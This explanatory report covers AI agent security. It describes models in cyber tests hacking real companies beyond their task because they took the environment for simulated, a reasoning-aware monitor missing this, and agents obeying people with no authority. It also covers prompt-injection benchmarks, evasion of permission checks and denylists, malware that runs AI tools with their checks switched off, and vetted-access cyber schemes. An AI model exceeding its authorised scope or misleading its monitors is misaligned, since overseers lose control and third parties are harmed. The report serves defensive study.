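The advice on instructions is to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if someone misconfigures the network and leaves the connection open. The second would then be false, and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is fake. The prompt should also list the permitted targets, which would have helped Opus 4.7 tell the fictional company from the real one.

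Real-time monitoring could have cut short runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was concerned that Anthropic's tests seemed to lack such monitoring. Anthropic has since tested new monitors on records of its incidents and says that those that block actions in real time reliably catch this behaviour.

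Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews records afterwards, did much worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model's reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Testers who follow Anthropic's advice to monitor a model's thinking should therefore also use a monitor that judges the actions without seeing that thinking.

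For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI no longer provides open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Staff must now justify each connection, and AISI is adding detailed network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

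## How much does the harness change what a model does?

Moving a model from a bare research set-up to a production harness can make it far less likely to act outside its permitted limits. Swapping one well-known harness for another usually has a much smaller effect. A harness can also check each action before it runs, though some methods of checking miss far more than others.

### The same model in different harnesses

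In July 2026, Zhou, Ke and colleagues tested every combination of four harnesses and five models (*AGENTS4D*, 2026). They made 328 test cases from 76 office tasks by planting a harmful instruction where the agent was likely to read it, such as in a file, a web page or its stored memory. In one case, the agent has to compile a staff manual, and a memo that falsely claims the authority of the personnel department steers it towards including private staff data.

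A run counted as unsafe if the agent carried out, or in some cases only attempted, a harmful action the researchers had specified beforehand. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe. The agent also completed the user's task in 4,344 of the unsafe runs, so a finished task is poor evidence that the agent behaved safely. The table gives the share of unsafe runs for each pairing.

| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
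|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.6% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 51.2% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 51.2% |

For a given model, the gap between the best and worst harness ranged from about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 13 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of model made a larger difference, with a gap of 33 to 39 points between the best and worst model in the same harness. Each pairing of model and harness ran each case only once, so some of the smaller differences between harnesses may be due to chance.

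The test probably understates what a harness can do. The researchers' software answered the harnesses' permission prompts automatically, so the test didn't measure the effect of asking a person first.

Other comparisons found larger effects. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs that measured how often agents take actions nobody requested during harmless tasks. Claude Code and Codex, which let an agent proceed fairly freely, had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The prompt also had an effect, as Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do.

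A single setting can also change how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. With GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, but 5.8% did when a second model reviewed its riskier actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without review and none of 720 succeeded with it. In this test, review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, but the choice of model made a larger difference.

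The harness affects a model's skill as well as its behaviour. In another study that Rashidi covers, researchers gave one model five harnesses for 33 capture-the-flag challenges. No harness was best on every challenge, and a system that combined several of them did better than any one alone. A capability test that uses a single harness may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

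The largest reported effect comes from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. After July, the company built a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. With a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), this rate "can drop over 100x".

This result is preliminary, and the report is inconsistent about what OpenAI tested. In one passage, the hundredfold drop is attributed to the ChatGPT harness. In a later one, the Codex harness can cut the rate to less than 1% of the baseline, which is the same reduction. OpenAI may have tested both products, or one passage may name the wrong product. The report doesn't give the baseline rate, the number of runs or the models. It also doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt, which in Codex encourages the model to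 stay within bounds.

OpenAI's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gaps between harnesses in the July benchmark. OpenAI compared a production system with the short, generic prompts it uses in research, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared four complete harnesses. The causes of the bad behaviour also differed. An instruction to stay within bounds directly addresses a model that goes beyond its task on its own, but it may do less for a model that mistakes an attacker's planted text for part of the job.

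### Asking the user

The oldest check is for the harness to pause before a risky action, show the user the command and wait for an answer. In Codex's standard mode, the agent can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has to ask before it contacts the network or does anything else outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve just that action or all actions of that type for the session.

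Users approve almost all the individual commands Claude asks to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans much more closely than individual commands.

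Anthropic measured the carelessness more directly with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

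The main drawback is interruption, and users' attempts to avoid it weaken security further. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Other users write rules that approve a whole class of commands in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule effectively switches the checks off.

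### Asking a second model

A second model can answer most of these prompts in the user's place. In Claude Code, this is called auto mode. Reading files and editing inside the project need no review. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

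The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the content of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user how to proceed.

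The second stage makes auto mode much less disruptive but somewhat less safe. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. However, the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. Because the sample is so small, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

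In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. In real use, 2.4% of the auto mode sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

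OpenAI's version, Auto-review, covers fewer actions because it considers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as changing who answers these requests without widening the sandbox. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

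On artificial test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of those caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it is no guarantee, because their testers found ways to mislead it. It also can't inspect what an agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look routine.

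### Applying a fixed rule

In the third method, a program checks each proposed action against a written policy and allows or refuses it, always giving the same answer to the same request. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed list of what it may do, with limits such as a maximum payment or a set of approved websites. The harness checks this list before every tool call and refuses the call if the checking service is unavailable. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds.

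Uchibeke tested the system by offering $5,000 in prizes to people who could talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, which left the decision mostly to the model, they succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a similar group failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke's company develops the system. The result also follows partly from the design, since persuading the model doesn't change a rule that forbids the action. The system depends on the harness calling it every time, and it can't stop a harmful action that the policy permits, such as a payment below the limit to the wrong approved supplier.

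How well a fixed rule works depends on its wording. Many developers write denylists, which name forbidden commands and allow the rest, but a different command can often achieve the same effect. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 denylists from public projects, which found that 69% to 98.6% could be evaded, depending on the kind of evasion. An allowlist, which permits only the commands it names, avoids this problem, but someone has to keep it up to date, and any legitimate command left off it is blocked.

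Enforcement helps even when the agent usually behaves well. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports on four coding agents given a file of written instructions, with or without a program that enforced the limits. With neutral instructions and no enforcement, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With enforcement, none did, and the program refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, it refused the agent seven times, including when the agent tried to use an administrator's token from a backup file.

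### Between the check and the action

With all three methods, the action that runs can differ from the one that was approved. Suppose a user approves a command that runs a project's test script. If another program or agent edits the script before the command starts, the command runs a version the user didn't approve. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The gap between check and use can be especially long when a person does the checking, and files may change before they answer the prompt.

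Rashidi's July 2026 review describes a set of 66 tasks in which 12% of agents' runs had a flaw that left a gap between a check and the action that relied on it, during which something could change. The researchers rewrote prompts, watched for changes and merged separate tools to shorten that gap. Together, these defences reduced the rate only to 8%. Agents that use a web browser face the same problem because a page can change after the agent has decided where to click.

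Some harnesses check an outside tool's description when the user installs the tool, then trust that description indefinitely, even if the developer changes it. Months can pass between the check and the tool's use. Rashidi suggests checking again immediately before each use.

Early versions of Claude Code could run code from a project before the user had said whether they trusted it. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

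Even if nothing changes, the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's examples it deletes the source code too.

Their system, Caper, deals with both problems by running the command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command without network access and gives a second model a short report of the effects. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the copy. The command runs only once, so any result Caper keeps comes from the same run that the second model reviewed.

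Wu and colleagues compared Caper with other methods, using the same model as the agent each time. The first column of results covers 682 development tasks that could easily cause harm. The second covers 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The third shows how often each method still blocked the command after the researchers replaced these tools with harmless ones.

| Method | Harm in development tasks | Harm from hidden behaviour | Harmless commands blocked |
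|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| CARE: fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS: the agent reviews its own changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier in this test, so Anthropic's own version might do better or worse. But a stricter reviewer wouldn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands when it didn't have the report of effects.

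Caper's decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox run added about half a second to each approved command. Each task cost 1.9 cents on average. Caper can't undo effects that leave the sandbox, so it cuts off the network. A malicious program could also run harmlessly during the check and do its damage later. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

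### What gets past the checks

Instructions and reviews reduce bad actions but don't reliably eliminate them. If an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands and a reviewer catches 89%, as auto mode did in the study of paid testers, 11 still run. How much damage they do depends on the sandbox. A command that deletes everything it can reach might destroy an hour's work in a disposable sandbox, or a company's records on a machine with access to the production database. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* therefore still recommends isolated environments.

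Isolation can't replace the checks either, because it doesn't distinguish wanted actions from unwanted ones. An agent whose job is to edit a customer database can delete the wrong records without leaving its sandbox. A fixed rule works well for enforcing exact limits, such as a maximum payment, but a second model is better suited to judging whether an action is what the user meant.

The sandbox should therefore come first, with limits tight enough that the worst action inside it is tolerable. Then only actions that cross its boundary need review. In OpenAI's sample, this left the user with three questions per 10,000 actions, few enough that they might read them.

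## How do everyday agent installations become a way in?

An agent on a developer's own computer usually runs with the developer's access. It can read the project and any keys stored nearby, run commands and send data over the network. It also reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, bug reports and package documentation. An attacker who takes control of the agent can do much of what the developer can do.

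Personal assistants often have even wider access. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that AISI used in its test of information leaks, can work with a user's files, email, calendar and online accounts, and it needs credentials for them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents a prime target for this reason. Some users let them control smart-home devices or trade shares.

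### Permission checks switched off

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building large software projects, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Nx has about six million installs a week. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack.

Installing one of these versions ran a script that searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and tried to use any AI coding tools it found there to help. Kurmi (2025), who analysed the attack for the security company StepSecurity, called it the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. The script started Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q with their permission checks switched off, according to CyberInsider's *Supply chain attack hits Nx npm package with 4.6M weekly downloads*.

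Many users switch off an agent's permission prompts for convenience. An attacker may then not need malware, since planted text could be enough to redirect the agent. The prompts protect against a mistaken or misled agent, but not against other software on the same machine. A careful user's settings would not have helped in the Nx attack, because a program running under the user's account can start the agent with any options.

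It is unclear how much the AI tools added to the theft. The script could also find sensitive files and extract credentials by itself.

### Credentials within reach

The Nx script uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*. GitHub disabled the known repositories on the morning of 27 August.

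The attack continued after npm removed the malicious packages. More than a day later, on the afternoon of 28 August, someone with access to victims' accounts began making private repositories public, exposing more than 5,500 within about ten hours. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that this second wave affected over 400 users and organisations and seemed to come from a single automated program. Tokens that expired within 24 hours would mostly have been useless by the time this wave began.

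The attackers had also got into Nx itself by stealing a credential. A flaw in one of the project's automated workflows let an outsider run commands, and the workflow had write access to the repository although it needed only read access. Write access was GitHub's default until 2023, when GitHub tightened the default for new repositories but left existing ones unchanged. The attackers used the extra access to reach the token Nx used to publish its packages.

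Nx no longer uses a publishing token. npm now recognises the project's build system directly, and a person must approve each release with a second login factor. Strumpflohner also advises developers to keep unencrypted keys out of configuration files and to check regularly what is stored on their machines.

### Control panels open to the internet

The owner of an OpenClaw agent controls it through a web page. By default, only the computer running the agent can open this page, and the project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for opening it from elsewhere. Many people put the page directly on the internet instead. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026.

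An open panel can let a stranger use the agent and its credentials. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) notes that the panels store credentials for several AI services. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes a case from 25 January in which a security researcher found hundreds of exposed panels through which an outsider could reach stored credentials and run commands.

Estimates of scale vary widely. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard found panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries and judged 12,812 installations vulnerable to remote takeover (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its count later that month was 135,000, while Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. longform.social attributes the gap to different dates and methods. Even the rise between Censys's January and March counts is hard to interpret, because the January search looked for page titles with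 the project's earlier names and could have missed other installations.

An exposed panel may still require a login. Most of the installations in Censys's January count asked for an authentication token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. But Uchibeke cites a count of 42,665 exposed installations, 93.4% of which had conditions that would let someone bypass the login. Both could be true if many installations asked for a token but ran versions with a flaw that made it ineffective. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attack code was already public for three serious OpenClaw flaws. These scans count the installations an attacker could try and don't measure how many attackers got in.

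### Plug-ins and packages from strangers

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are written instructions for a type of task and sometimes include programs. Uchibeke cites Cisco research on ClawHavoc, an attack that placed at least 824 malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry, about 20% of the total. Some contained planted instructions, and others stole tokens or gave the attacker hidden remote access. The share may be very different now, since Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

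Skills are difficult to vet because, unlike program code, they only describe how to reach a goal and leave the model to choose which tools to use at run time. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read. A reviewer can check the programs that come with a skill, but can't be sure what an agent will do with its instructions.

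Ordinary software packages carry a similar risk, whether an agent or a person installs them. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised packages across three attacks, including the one on Nx. The malicious Nx versions lacked the signed record that shows where a package was built. This helped the Nx team recognise them as fake, but people could still install them from npm.

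### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one text. According to Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw and similar agents put the user's request, stored memories, skill descriptions and every tool result into the same record.

If an agent reads a web page containing a sentence addressed to it, the model has to work out that the sentence is not a request from its user. Nothing in the design enforces the distinction. Many agents are given warnings against planted instructions, but these warnings are also part of the text the model reads, and later text can override them. An agent that saves notes for future sessions may also save the planted text.

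Attack success rates in 2026 ranged from 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models in the Trajectory Labs test to about 75% in Uchibeke's prize contest, where the agent's policy was permissive. The contestants could respond when the agent refused, whereas an attacker who plants text in a file gets only one try each time an agent reads it.

Even the lowest rate leaves a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. Planting text takes little effort, and an assistant that reads its owner's email accepts text from anyone who has the address. If each attempt has a 0.09% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 59%.

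The agent's access determines what a successful attack can do. Uchibeke cites Bhattarai and Vu's argument that the dangerous combination is reading untrusted text, holding private data and being able to act on the outside world. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the data to an attacker. Removing any one of them blocks that theft. For example, a company could have one agent summarise bug reports from the public without any keys or outside connections. A separate agent with access to the code could then work only from requests that an employee has checked.

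Some tools enforce such limits automatically. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, which blocks a browser-using agent from sending any request that a set policy doesn't allow. In a test, it blocked all 12 simulated injection attacks and added 7 to 15% to response times. Twelve attacks are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but the method doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

Agents with broad access can also cause harm without hidden text. In another study that Uchibeke cites, researchers ran six agents with long-term memory and command-line access for 14 days. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and disclosed US social security numbers after someone changed one verb in the request.

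### Flaws in the agents' own defences

The software that is supposed to confine an agent also needs regular repair. OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws within about six months of its release in November 2025. Pirch and colleagues count five critical flaws and 41 of high severity. The total is high partly because many people were looking for flaws, but each fix protects only the users who install it.

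Pirch and colleagues also examined the defences of four agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, in which Nvidia wraps OpenClaw in a protected environment. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that restricts access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code can interfere with the file restrictions.

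The result for NemoClaw is surprising because Nvidia designed it with a policy engine that runs in a separate process, where a compromised agent can't override it. The separate engine probably doesn't enforce every rule, which would leave the rules inside the agent's own process vulnerable. Someone who buys a product with a sandbox therefore still doesn't know which files and connections the sandbox protects. Pirch and colleagues conclude that operators need detailed knowledge and careful configuration to run these agents securely, which is a lot to ask of someone installing a personal assistant.

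The study excludes coding agents such as Claude Code, whose makers control the tools and permissions more tightly. These agents have had flaws too, such as the missing trust check that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code.

The services that agents connect to can have similar gaps. Uchibeke describes a 2026 flaw in a Microsoft Azure server that supplies tools to agents. The server checked users' identities but had no rule limiting what they could make it do, so someone with a valid login could make it send requests it should have refused. Another survey he cites found at least 492 such tool servers on the internet with neither a login nor encryption.

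### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, reached internal data at Anthropic through business software from other companies, not through Anthropic's own agents. The weakness resembled that of a plug-in because the outside software had standing access to company data.

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for researchers who look for flaws and report them. It says its agents got into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours, using vulnerabilities in tools for sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that neither the names of the software suppliers nor the specific flaws are public.

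Anthropic confirms the intrusion but says it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. The company says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the work. The failed attempts count in favour of Anthropic's own defences, although an attacker needs only one route that works.

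According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, the systems held business contacts for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

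The companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Both companies have a motive to favour their own account. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so a dramatic finding is good advertising, while Anthropic has a reputation for security to protect.

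Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request and considered the findings significant. He thought that applications connected to a company's systems are a difficult problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic's monitoring partly worked. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and cut off access the same day. But "some" implies that Anthropic missed part of the activity, and the agents had already reached sensitive material. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws.

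### Basic hygiene

A few measures of runtime hygiene, the routine care of an agent's runtime, would have changed most of these cases. The most widely useful is to keep long-lived credentials off the machine where the agent runs and give the agent narrow, short-lived ones through a proxy when it needs them. The Nx script would have found little worth stealing, and intruders at an open OpenClaw panel would have gained fewer keys.

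Running the agent in a sandbox that contains only the current project limits the damage further. Users who want to switch off permission prompts should do so only in the sandbox. New packages and skills should also run there first, because their installation scripts can do harm before anyone uses them.

Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious Nx versions, since npm removed them within hours. But the wait also delays security fixes, so an operator needs a way to install urgent ones at once. This is especially important for OpenClaw, whose developers have had to repair many flaws. Securing its control panel takes even less work, because the default setting already keeps it off the internet.

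A company can keep a list of all connected business software with access to its data, remove applications it no longer uses and restrict what the others can read. These steps could have reduced what Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic. Only the suppliers could fix the flaws in their products, so the company also needs to be able to disconnect an application quickly.

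## Who may use a cyber-capable model with fewer restrictions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their cyber safeguards for security workers they have vetted, an arrangement called trusted access. As of late 2026, individuals who prove their identity can get more help with defensive work from either company, but only organisations can apply for the tiers meant for writing attacks. Both schemes rely on identity and stated purpose being good guides to how someone will use a model.

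### How the schemes developed

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. It expected many cyber-capable models, including open ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to benefit first. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while a few organisations received more permissive models.

In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a limited preview, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

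The present tiers date from August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires further approval on top of Red. One reason for caution is that, according to OpenAI, researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

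Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April, Project Glasswing gave about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Nvidia, access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Another 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, joined in June. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security workers use Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

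On 6 October, Anthropic replaced both with a single three-tier programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's ordinary models block most cyber work, so defenders need another route. Every tier includes Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

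Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program. Shao reports that it offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models, without cyber guardrails.

### One applicant, two schemes

Suppose a freelance researcher thinks she has found a flaw in a popular open-source program. She wants a model to confirm it and write a working exploit, so that the maintainers take her report seriously.

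An individual who wants to use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions can apply for Daybreak Blue. Applicants must be at least 18, verify their identity and describe their work. Daybreak is off by default, so approved users still have to switch it on when they make a request. GPT-6 Sol will then refuse less often. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. GPT-6 Astra also keeps its standard safeguards for most individuals, although OpenAI has let some researchers test it for defensive work.

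Blue would help her confirm the flaw but probably not write the exploit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests in a test, such as getting round a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

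Blue made so little difference because it removes only the classifiers, and the model itself is also trained to refuse such requests. OpenAI therefore trains separate Cyber models and offers them only through Red, which individuals can't apply for.

At Anthropic, the researcher applies for Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, she needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She also describes her work and confirms that she meets account-security requirements. The company aims to decide within two days. Approval gives her Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards for tasks such as confirming vulnerabilities, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations.

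Anthropic now relaxes the safeguards on its strongest models for freelancers, while OpenAI generally does so only on weaker ones. This reverses their positions in the spring, when OpenAI was admitting individuals and Anthropic offered Mythos only to organisations it had chosen.

Now suppose she joins a small company that does penetration testing, which means attacking clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof of the company's record, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A small company without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. It must also have public information about its services and provide a recent test report or client reference. Anthropic aims to complete reviews within two weeks, but they are taking longer because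 of high demand.

Approval lets a company use the model only on its own systems. To test clients' systems, as a security-testing firm would, the company must apply again and show that its staff will operate the model and review everything the client receives.

A company's administrator submits its application to OpenAI for Red. Approved users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but their customers may not use the model. A security company must join a separate partner programme to build a model into its products. OpenAI launched that programme in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

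### The terms compared

The table shows the published terms in late 2026. Zero data retention means that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Blue: individuals, organisations and governments. Red: businesses and other organisations | Defense: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized: organisations only, with up to 75 and 25 users |
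| What the company checks | Identity, intended use, risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely | Defense: identity and a description of the work. Red Team: also a record of security work. Specialized: also authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team doesn't meet |
| Which restrictions it lifts | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models. Red: fewer refusals on newer models too, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Defense: incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws. Red Team: adds authorised attacks and exploit development. Specialized: adds attack tests on critical infrastructure |
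| What stays blocked for everyone | Attacks with malicious intent, or without or beyond the owner's permission | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious aim |
| Data retention | Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers arrange separately | Anthropic keeps data on everyone except organisations with an exemption |
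| Government involvement | Governments can apply as users, but the terms give them no role in approving others | The US government takes part in reviewing every Specialized application |
| Grounds for withdrawal | None listed. Users must follow the cyber abuse policy and keep to the approved scope | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies, or serving customers without approval |

The retention rules can exclude customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic normally requires human review of safety alerts, but Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support it, so only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption can join. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI requires customers to set up a separate safety-processing system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

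Anthropic gives the US government a more direct role than OpenAI does. A foreign operator that wants Specialized Access to test its own power grid must go through a review that involves US officials. Most operators can avoid this review because Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for ordinary protection of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI has mostly dealt with governments through briefings, testing and partnerships. In April, it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI also gave the model to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

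### Wide access or a chosen group?

OpenAI argues for wide access partly on grounds of fairness. In April, it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed deciding access by objective criteria, such as identity verification, and wanted to automate the decisions over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

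The other part of the argument is that defenders have limited time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", the period before advanced attack skills become widely available. Millions of organisations have software to protect, and any that can't use a strong model during this period will face the attacks that follow without having used one to prepare.

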